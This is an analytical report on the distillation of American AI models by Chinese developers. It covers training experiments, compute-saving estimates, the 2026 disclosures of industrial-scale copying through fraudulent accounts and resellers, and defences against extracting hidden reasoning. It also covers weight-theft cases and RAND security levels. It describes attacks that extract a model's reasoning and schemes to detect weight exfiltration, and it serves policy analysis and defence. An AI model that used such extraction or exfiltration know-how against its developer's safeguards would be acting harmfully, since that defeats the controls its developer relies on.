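R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps of 512 answers each, more than five million answers in total. The model began to write longer answers and go back over its own work without being shown how. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples at the start and further rounds of training. R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME and scored lower on GPQA, but it was much better at following instructions.

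R1-Zero is strong evidence that a developer with a good base model can produce reasoning ability without a teacher model. The test isn't quite clean, because DeepSeek acknowledges that its pretraining pages contained many answers by OpenAI's models. As a check, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before the first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version Alibaba had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve reasoning in a model that has never seen a reasoning model's traces, though this one remained far weaker than R1-Zero.

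The 32-billion-weight Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME after training only on R1's answers, compared with 47% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) used a far smaller distillation set, R1's answers to 920 old AIME problems, including the roughly 15% that were wrong.

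### What each stage added to Olmo 3

Most developers publish only the finished model, which makes it hard to see how much distillation contributed. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released the data and intermediate models from every stage of training. Their work therefore shows how imitation and reinforcement learning work together.

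The first stage of fine-tuning for the 32-billion-weight reasoning model used about 2.25 million examples. Most of the reasoning traces came from R1 and from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. For some programming problems the team generated up to 16 answers and kept those that passed automatic tests. It also removed unfinished reasoning, mentions of other developers and passages that reflected Chinese political values.

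After this stage the model scored 66.2% on AIME 2025. The team then trained the model to imitate more traces, this time from the newer Qwen3 32B, and found that this "outright hurts" performance. The same traces raised the score to 70.7% when the team paired each with a worse answer from a tiny Qwen model and trained Olmo to prefer the better one. Reinforcement learning raised it to 72.5%, and a longer run, released as Olmo 3.1, reached 78.1%.

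Imitation thus produced most of Olmo's final score on this test and then stopped helping, while reinforcement learning was still producing gains when the team ran out of compute. On a test of following precise instructions, however, nearly half of Olmo's final score came from the later stages. It scored 37.0% after imitation and 68.1% at the end.

### Choosing a teacher

Lu and Liu tested whether a follower should always copy the strongest model it can reach. They used 24 teachers of four sizes, each pretrained on between 10 billion and 300 billion tokens. Every student had 1.7 billion weights and trained on 50 billion tokens. Lu and Liu tried several values of α for each teacher and reported the best.

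The strongest teacher, with 8 billion weights and 300 billion tokens of training, improved the student's average accuracy on 15 tests by 2.8% relative to ordinary pretraining. A teacher of the student's size with the same amount of training improved it by 4.3%, so a stronger teacher can produce a worse student. Even a teacher that was smaller than the student and was trained on less text improved it by 1.3%. These were small models, and the students had access to the teachers' full probabilities, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well someone could copy a frontier model through its public service.

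Studies of text-only distillation have found similar results. In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025), student models trained on answers from AM-Thinking-v1 did better on every benchmark than those trained on answers from R1 or Qwen3-235B. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) cites a controlled experiment in which students got worse when trained on explanations that a model wrote after being given the correct answer. Anyone copying a model that hides its reasoning may therefore harm the student by inventing plausible reasoning to fit the answers they bought.

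### Estimates of the compute saved

The distillation step takes little compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the R1 distillation set at about 4 billion tokens. By the 6*ND* rule, one pass over it with a 32-billion-weight student takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/5,000 of Epoch's estimate for R1's training. This excludes the student's pretraining, which Alibaba had already done.

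A fairer measure of distillation's benefit is how much more pretraining the student would have needed to get the same scores without a teacher. Epoch AI found that models trained on R1's outputs would have needed several times more compute to match their scores on GPQA, and hundreds of times more or beyond on MATH. For broad ability, it "weakly" concluded that distillation could reduce the compute needed by a factor of several, but probably not ten.

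Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence for the broad estimate is thin. Part of that evidence is Olmo 3, which trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen3 32B. Epoch writes that Olmo outperformed the best open models of its size, but Ettinger and colleagues say only that it narrowed the gap to them. Olmo 3.1 beat Qwen3 32B on AIME 2025 (78.1% to 70.9%) but lost on GPQA (57.5% to 67.3%). A sixfold saving is therefore too generous, especially since some of the saving must have come from better data and methods unrelated to distillation.

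Epoch's other broad example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which probably have several times fewer weights than the models they learned from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But OpenAI has full access to the larger models, so an outsider may not do as well. Epoch also misclassifies the R1 experiment as distillation with full probabilities. DeepSeek describes ordinary fine-tuning on generated examples, which doesn't require those probabilities, so Epoch's estimate for narrow skills is more relevant to outside customers than Epoch suggests.

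Several things could reduce the saving. Ability drops as students get smaller, and Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of skills. Distilled models may also be tuned to particular benchmarks and do worse elsewhere. American companies could keep their best models to themselves. A follower also still needs its own reinforcement learning, including the training tasks and graders.

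### Whether distilled data is more than a start

Some developers think people have greatly exaggerated the importance of distillation to Chinese progress. They think a teacher model's answers mainly give the student model enough skill to solve some problems, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then produces the real gains. That stage uses the student's own attempts, so cutting off access to American models would not stop it. Chinese companies could get their starting examples by paying experts at home, or by letting a model make many attempts and fine-tuning it on the successful ones, but using American models is cheaper and quicker.

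Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, gives distillation somewhat more weight in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He estimated that two Chinese companies accused of copying Anthropic's Claude could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion, and he thinks ten times as much could "meaningfully improve" a model's later training. But he doubts distillation is a crucial factor for the leading Chinese companies. Adding a teacher's outputs to a training pipeline is itself a research problem, and some teachers unexpectedly make students worse. He also agrees that reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts, which take up most of its computation.

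The experiments support parts of both positions. R1-Zero shows that a large base model can learn without a teacher's reasoning, at least in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) gives some support to the claim that human experts could replace the teacher. It had a model learn from expert solutions. With 128 attempts at each problem, the model solved about as many as a student of the much larger Qwen3-235B did. Weaker models gained less from the method.

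A teacher model can give a student more than a start. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sorted questions by how often a base model answered them correctly in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning gained little on questions that the model almost never got right, as expected, because the method learns nothing when every attempt fails. A student distilled by DeepSeek improved on those questions too, but a second student, which had learned reasoning patterns without new knowledge, did not. A teacher can therefore supply knowledge that trial and error would be slow to find, and a follower without a teacher would miss that knowledge most.

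It is harder to estimate from these experiments how many months distillation saves China. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimated that without distillation China's lag could almost double, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. This is one expert's judgement, but it fits the experiments reasonably well. Using several times less compute would matter a great deal to companies short of chips, and R1-Zero suggests that losing this saving would slow them down without stopping them.

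### Students that beat their teachers

In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his staff to stop distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese outlet's paraphrase, quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reasoned that distillation could keep closing the gap with the frontier but that it would be "difficult to truly surpass" it this way. American officials have gone further, saying that distilled models don't match the originals' full performance.

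A student model can sometimes match or outperform its teacher. In Lu and Liu's experiment, a teacher that averaged 37.8% on the tests improved a student that would have scored 40.1% without it. The student learned from the original text as well as from the teacher's probabilities. *Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (2026) reports students that matched or exceeded their teachers in narrow fields. Olmo 3.1 scored 80.6% on AIME 2024, about the same as R1, one of its teachers, which has about 20 times as many weights. R1 still scored much higher on GPQA.

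A student model can outperform its teacher model, and filtering is one reason. Suppose the teacher solves a problem only one time in ten. In 16 attempts, it has an 81% chance of solving it at least once, and a developer who can check the answers keeps only the correct ones. The student then learns from work that is better than the teacher's usual performance. A student can also combine the strengths of several teachers and improve further through reinforcement learning.

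Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, which Lambert attributes largely to good distillation from Opus. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) compares American and Chinese models more directly. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, beat it on ten private hacking tests, which included taking over accounts at a major American bank. The flaws were not public, so GLM-5.1 could not have memorised them. But nobody has proved the distillation, and ten tests in one field are weak evidence of general ability. Anthropic and OpenAI had also released newer models by then, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and both beat GLM-5.1.

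A model can therefore beat its teacher without overtaking the leading laboratory, because the model that outsiders can query is seldom the leader's best for long. Zhang's remark is more convincing as a warning about habits, since a laboratory that spends its time reproducing the last release has less time for its own ideas. Zhang acknowledged that giving up distillation was causing ByteDance to fall behind. Hindustan Times notes that ByteDance has other revenue and can afford to offer weaker models for a while, unlike some of its Chinese rivals.

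## Reports of large-scale copying through the public services of American companies

American companies had been complaining about distillation for about a year and a half when Zhang told ByteDance's staff to stop doing it. In early 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's app became the most popular free iPhone app, OpenAI announced that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Detailed figures came a year later.

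### The disclosures of February 2026

In a February 2026 memo to Congress about Chinese distillation, OpenAI described a "maturing ecosystem" whose methods changed as the company's protections did, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Google reported similar activity without naming anyone, including one campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to extract its model's reasoning.

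Anthropic gave more detail on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each made up of a request and Claude's answer. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the three companies had gone through resellers.

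MiniMax made over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, over 150,000, or about 1% of the total. MiniMax concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot targeted those skills as well as data analysis, computer use and image interpretation, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. It also had Claude write inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid censored topics.

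DeepSeek also used Claude as a grader. Many reinforcement-learning tasks have no answer that a simple program can check, but a strong model can score the attempts. CNAS gives the example of converting a large program to another programming language while preserving every feature. According to Anthropic, copiers also use Claude to produce tens of thousands of practice tasks. American models can therefore contribute to a student model's reinforcement learning even if the student never imitates their answers.

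Anthropic said it had identified each company "with high confidence" from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It checked the timing of MiniMax's requests against that company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Such evidence could identify a company convincingly, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check it.

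CNAS noticed that the three campaigns followed a similar playbook and suggested that someone might be coordinating them. A more ordinary explanation is that the companies bought access from the same kind of reseller. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests, which makes it difficult to say exactly how many exchanges were for training.

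### The White House memorandum and the charge against Alibaba

On 23 April the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on what it called "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. The office said the foreign organisations responsible were mainly in China and previewed steps to help American companies defend themselves and to hold the copiers accountable. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), which, according to CNAS, would direct the government to identify, punish and deter unauthorised extraction. Shepard (2026) reported in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that lawmakers were still considering penalties in September. In a commentary for Lawfare, Bahrad Sokhansanj urged policymakers to ask how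 much distillation contributes to the threat before they commit to new restrictions.

In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude. Its fuller account of 10 September, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic named seven Chinese developers: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime. The table gives Anthropic's totals for four of them, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

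| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | June and July |

These four totals add up to about 190 million, more than eleven times the figure in February. In July DeepSeek was sending about 860,000 requests a day, several times the total Anthropic had attributed to it in the first report. Some of the increase may come from better detection.

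Alibaba's traffic peaked at almost three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. If all the accounts were active, each averaged about one request every 100 seconds. The requests carried an identical instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning, and Alibaba used the results to fine-tune its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. The shared instruction allowed Anthropic to treat the accounts as one operation, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Identifying who ran the operation takes further evidence, of the kind Anthropic described in February.

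Some of what Anthropic reported was not distillation in the strict sense. Alibaba also used Claude to build its training software and to do research on model design, much as any programmer might. Moonshot passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's, about 300,000 times in ten days. DeepSeek did the same with some people using its models through outside programming tools. Real customers' questions are good training material, but Moonshot and DeepSeek may also have wanted to give those customers better answers.

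Passing on the questions revealed information from Chinese companies' customers to an American company. Anthropic said some exchanges contained sensitive information from individuals, multinational companies and people linked to governments. One question came from someone linked to China's People's Liberation Army who wanted help analysing surveillance footage, according to ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

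### The federal advisory of 8 September

Two days before Anthropic's September report, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying, which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered it.

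The agencies went further than Anthropic in linking specific American models to specific Chinese ones. They said Moonshot had used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also said MiniMax had used Claude and Gemini for its M2 model, and StepFun had used versions of Claude and GPT-5 for Step 4's programming skills. Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

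Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, and Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for part of that time. Training a model of Kimi K3's size takes longer than that, so Fable 5's answers probably affected only the last stages.

Anthropic's own report doesn't clearly support the claim either. Anthropic said that only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. According to Infobae, Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the defences were too strong, and most of the questions Moonshot passed on went to Opus. The agencies may have known of traffic that Anthropic couldn't see. Cloud companies also sell access to Claude, and Amazon promises that the model's developer will not see its customers' requests or the answers, as CNAS points out.

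The advisory contains a few careless entries. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and build on, so no one needs a fraudulent account to use it. DeepSeek's list includes "GPT-4 Nano", but OpenAI never released a model with that name. The agencies probably meant GPT-4.1 nano.

### Dates that don't fit

A more serious problem is the timing in the agencies' claim about DeepSeek. They wrote that the company distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of those models came out after DeepSeek had released both V3, on 26 December 2024, and R1, on 20 January 2025.

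| American model on DeepSeek's list | Release |
| --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | April 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 |

None of these models could have helped train the original V3 or R1. The agencies may have meant later versions, because DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in time for both updates, and the Gemini previews in time for the second. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, too late for either update. They could have contributed to later members of the V3 family, such as V3.2, whose final version came out in December 2025. Either the agencies gave the wrong period or they combined evidence about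 several models under two names.

The remaining models on the list are GPT-4, GPT-4o and variants, none of which is a reasoning model. GPT-4o is far weaker than R1 in mathematics, so R1 can't have acquired its mathematical ability simply by imitating GPT-4o. The list is therefore poor evidence that copying produced R1.

It doesn't clear DeepSeek of distillation, though. OpenAI's models were available before V3, and DeepSeek has acknowledged that the pages it used for pretraining contained many of those models' answers. Anthropic's evidence about 2026 does not depend on the agencies' dates. DeepSeek may also have copied models that the agencies left out.

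The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of data obtained by distillation. The figure is incomplete, but DeepSeek never presented it as the full cost. Its report on V3 said the sum covered only the official training run, not earlier research or experiments on data.

### Volume and benefit

The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' AI development. That inference is weak. Scale is good evidence that the companies wanted the data, but they could have wanted it for a modest improvement. On Interconnects, Nathan Lambert called quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact".

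To put the February figures in proportion, CNAS compared Lambert's estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens with R1's fine-tuning data, which Epoch AI estimated at about 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS wrote that even split three ways, the copied text would exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude". An even split would give each company only eight to 21 times as much as R1's set. The actual split was also very uneven. At Lambert's number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning set.

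CNAS also argued that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would not keep distilling if it didn't help them. This is a reasonable argument that distillation has some value, but even a small benefit would have been worth the expense. Output from Fable costs $50 per million tokens, according to Exame. Even at that price, 400 billion tokens would have cost $20 million, and the companies were using older models and shared subscriptions. Training a frontier model costs far more than that.

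CNAS also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It adds that China has few firms like those in America that sell expert answers and training tasks, so Chinese developers may be using American models as a substitute. If so, distillation could matter more to Chinese companies than the number of tokens suggests, but it would matter less as Chinese suppliers improved.

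Measuring the benefit directly would require training a Chinese developer's model twice, with and without the copied data. CNAS acknowledges that outsiders have neither the original model nor the data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores don't show how much copying helped. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than in abstract puzzles, but this may be because programming and science are easier to copy or because Chinese companies put more work into the skills that customers pay for.

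### The accusers' interests

The companies making the accusations compete with the companies they accuse, and some also want particular policies. Anthropic has long supported export controls on chips. In its February disclosure, it argued that people had wrongly taken Chinese progress as a sign that the controls were failing, when much of that progress depended on copying American models. It added that copying on this scale requires advanced chips and so strengthens the case for controls.

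CNAS argues nearly the opposite, that distillation frees China's scarce chips for other work because American data centres generate the copied answers. CNAS is more convincing here, since fine-tuning on another model's text takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed for pretraining. Chips still limit how much a lab can do with what it learns from copying, but that is true of all AI research.

The agencies' timing was also convenient, as they published their advisory weeks before Xi Jinping was due in Washington for a summit. Their agreement with Anthropic is only partly independent evidence, because Anthropic had been sharing its findings with the authorities. On the other hand, Google reported the same kind of activity without accusing anyone by name, and the agencies listed models from four American developers. Large-scale copying very likely took place. The exact totals are less certain,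 and claims about what a particular Chinese model gained from a particular American one are even less certain.

### Replies from China and copying elsewhere

China's government rejected the accusations. Liu Chang, an embassy spokesperson, called them a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", Shepard reported. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Neither spokesperson addressed the account numbers or the named models. The six companies did not immediately respond to Shepard's requests for comment.

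Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told a House committee in April that the campaigns were serious and the United States should prevent them, but that they "do not fully explain" Chinese progress (Chan, 2026). He argued that distillation can improve a model only so far and that Chinese laboratories also have ideas of their own, such as DeepSeek's sparse attention and a Moonshot design that handles very long texts with much less memory and compute. He thought Chinese laboratories had stayed close behind by combining efficiency, smuggled chips, rented foreign compute and distillation.

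Chan gave no estimate of how much each factor contributed. But a company can't get a new attention mechanism by collecting a chatbot's answers, because the answers don't reveal the model's internal design. His examples are therefore good evidence of independent ability, at least in making models cheaper to train and run.

American developers copy too. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget. American developers also pretrain on other people's books and web pages, often without asking, and build on Chinese open-weight models. The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 on reasoning traces from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Chan notes that Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

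DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows people to train other models on its output, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid this for Claude, which it doesn't offer in China. The difference matters for law and policy, but it doesn't affect how much a model learns, so an American start-up can legally gain from R1 in the same way that a Chinese one gains illicitly from Claude.

### Anthropic's new defences

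On 12 October Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that, according to "early evidence", new methods had cut the number of reasoning tokens harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic considers these tokens the most valuable material for a copier. Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported the reduction as 10 to 100 times fewer tokens.

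Anthropic restricted the movement of Claude's reasoning between accounts and added an automatic filter to detect attempts to extract it. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts, limited usage and began charging for some blocked requests. Anthropic said the filter wrongly blocks fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic lost trillions of tokens of paid traffic because of the measures, that the results rest on internal evaluations, and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold.

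A 90% reduction in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as all three companies combined had in the February report, while a 99% reduction would leave about 1.5 million. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so if a copier switches to accounts that look like ordinary customers, the measured total falls even though the copying continues.

Anthropic's protection for reasoning also doesn't cover every account on every model. It applies to all accounts that use Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's programming interface, but for Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there, but an older account could still be used to copy from a model only slightly behind the best.

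The reduction also doesn't cover text that a copier gets without querying Claude. Some of the accused companies bought transcripts of users' conversations from resellers, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The people in those conversations may have been ordinary customers, so a filter designed to detect extraction may not block them. The transcripts contain finished answers and perhaps the steps of a programming task, even if Claude's full reasoning is hidden. They are less useful than reasoning traces for teaching a model to reason, but they are still examples of good work.

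OpenAI reported a similar success in November, in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In an internal test, automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. OpenAI measured how often test attacks succeeded, while Anthropic estimated how much real copiers obtained, so the two results don't show which company is better protected. Both results concern hidden reasoning, and both companies still have to show customers the answers they sell.

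American companies also cannot take back what Chinese developers have already collected. CNAS warns that once one Chinese company has trained an open-weight model on Claude's answers, others can learn from that model without sending Anthropic any requests.

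## Theft of model weights, code and training material

Distillation gives a rival only what a model will write for a customer. The weights, program code and training tasks stay with the developer and its contractors, so a rival has to steal them unless the developer shares them. As of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The best-documented cases of 2026 involved documents, code and training material.

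Intruders have reached other parts of leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email systems. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of the company's AI technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but made no public announcement. Its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

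### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described the data centres where Google trains and runs large models, including its own AI chips, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The trade secrets in the case did not include any model's weights.

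In June 2022 Ding was discussing a post as chief technology officer with a young Chinese company, Rongshu, and in 2023, while still at Google, he founded his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. A Zhisuan document mentioned experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. In December 2023 he downloaded the files to his own computer, and less than two weeks later he resigned.

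In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage also requires that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence on that point, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The evidence of Ding's interest in the Chinese government came from the last months of 2023, after he had stopped copying. The judge wrote that even this evidence showed only an "intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

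On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too lenient, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Before the hearing, The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* had predicted that the sentence would depend partly on the value of what Ding took. A range that low suggests that the court assigned little or no monetary value to it. But valuing a theft by the owner's loss may leave out most of what a rival could gain.

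The Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal, and Ding against his conviction. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and on three related firms, saying that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan its first funding. MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

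Ding's case is good evidence that one employee can take a lot of valuable material, but it does little to show that such theft changes the race. Zhisuan developed a software platform for training models but never became one of China's leading developers. Chip blueprints help only a company that can get comparable chips made, which export controls make difficult. The software for coordinating chips is probably easier to reuse, though Google wrote some of it for its own hardware.

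### The breach at Mercor

Mercor, an American start-up, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training material for AI companies. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In spring 2026 it confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected by an attack on widely used software (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. The samples it published appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Reports that the gang also had customers' training datasets were unconfirmed.

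The size of the stolen data is little guide to its contents. At four bytes per token, R1's 6.4 billion tokens of fine-tuning data would take up roughly 26 gigabytes, less than 1% of four terabytes. Four terabytes could also be about 4,000 hours of video interviews. Lapsus$ may therefore have the training tasks of several frontier developers, or none.

The asking price for a non-exclusive copy of the archive was allegedly $1 million, according to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*. Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so if the archive contained one week of their work, a buyer would get it for about a tenth of what Mercor paid. Kannegieter expects Chinese developers to try to obtain such data, but he gives no evidence that any of them bought it. He also raises the concern that the breach exposed how Mercor's customers develop their models. Meta paused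 its work with Mercor and began investigating, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026).

*Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July Mercor was telling investors it could raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice the figure of nine months earlier. The talks were at an early stage, but they suggest that investors care more about Mercor's ability to commission new tasks than about its stock of old ones, which is all a thief gets.

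### Five levels of security

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels (SL), each based on which attackers a developer could probably stop. The table follows the short definitions in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

| Level | Attacks that the developer could probably stop |
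| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Attacks by criminal syndicates or insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers |

The fourth and fifth levels differ mainly in how badly a state wants the weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes a top-priority operation as equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. That is more than the cost of training a frontier model, which *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, estimates at hundreds of millions of dollars. A state would spend that much only to save time or to get an ability it could not develop itself.

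Developers' public commitments fall well short of full protection against theft by states. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, some promise to protect their weights from cybercrime syndicates and insiders, roughly Security Level 3 (SL3), while others make no public promise. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers criminals, corporate spies and its own employees. It also covers state programmes that attack broadly, but not a state that devises a new attack for one target, according to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Anthropic expected to need protection against state-level theft later, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically.

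These commitments date from 2025 or earlier, and a commitment is weaker evidence than an outside test. Some developers may have improved since. But the standard for SL5 was still under revision in May 2026, so SL5 is better treated as a goal than as a description of any company's security. Developers also lack governments' classified intelligence about threats.

A defence can be useful even if it only slows a thief down. *Verifying LLM Inference* proposes checks on a model's output that would increase the time needed to smuggle out weights unnoticed from minutes or hours to days or years. A one-terabyte file takes about 17 minutes to copy at a gigabyte per second, but more than three years at ten kilobytes per second, by which time the model would be obsolete.

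### Thefts that nobody has reported

The public record contains only thefts that somebody noticed and disclosed. Ding copied files for eleven months and was still working at Google eight months later. An intelligence service would probably be more careful than he was, and a company that discovers a theft may keep it quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors.

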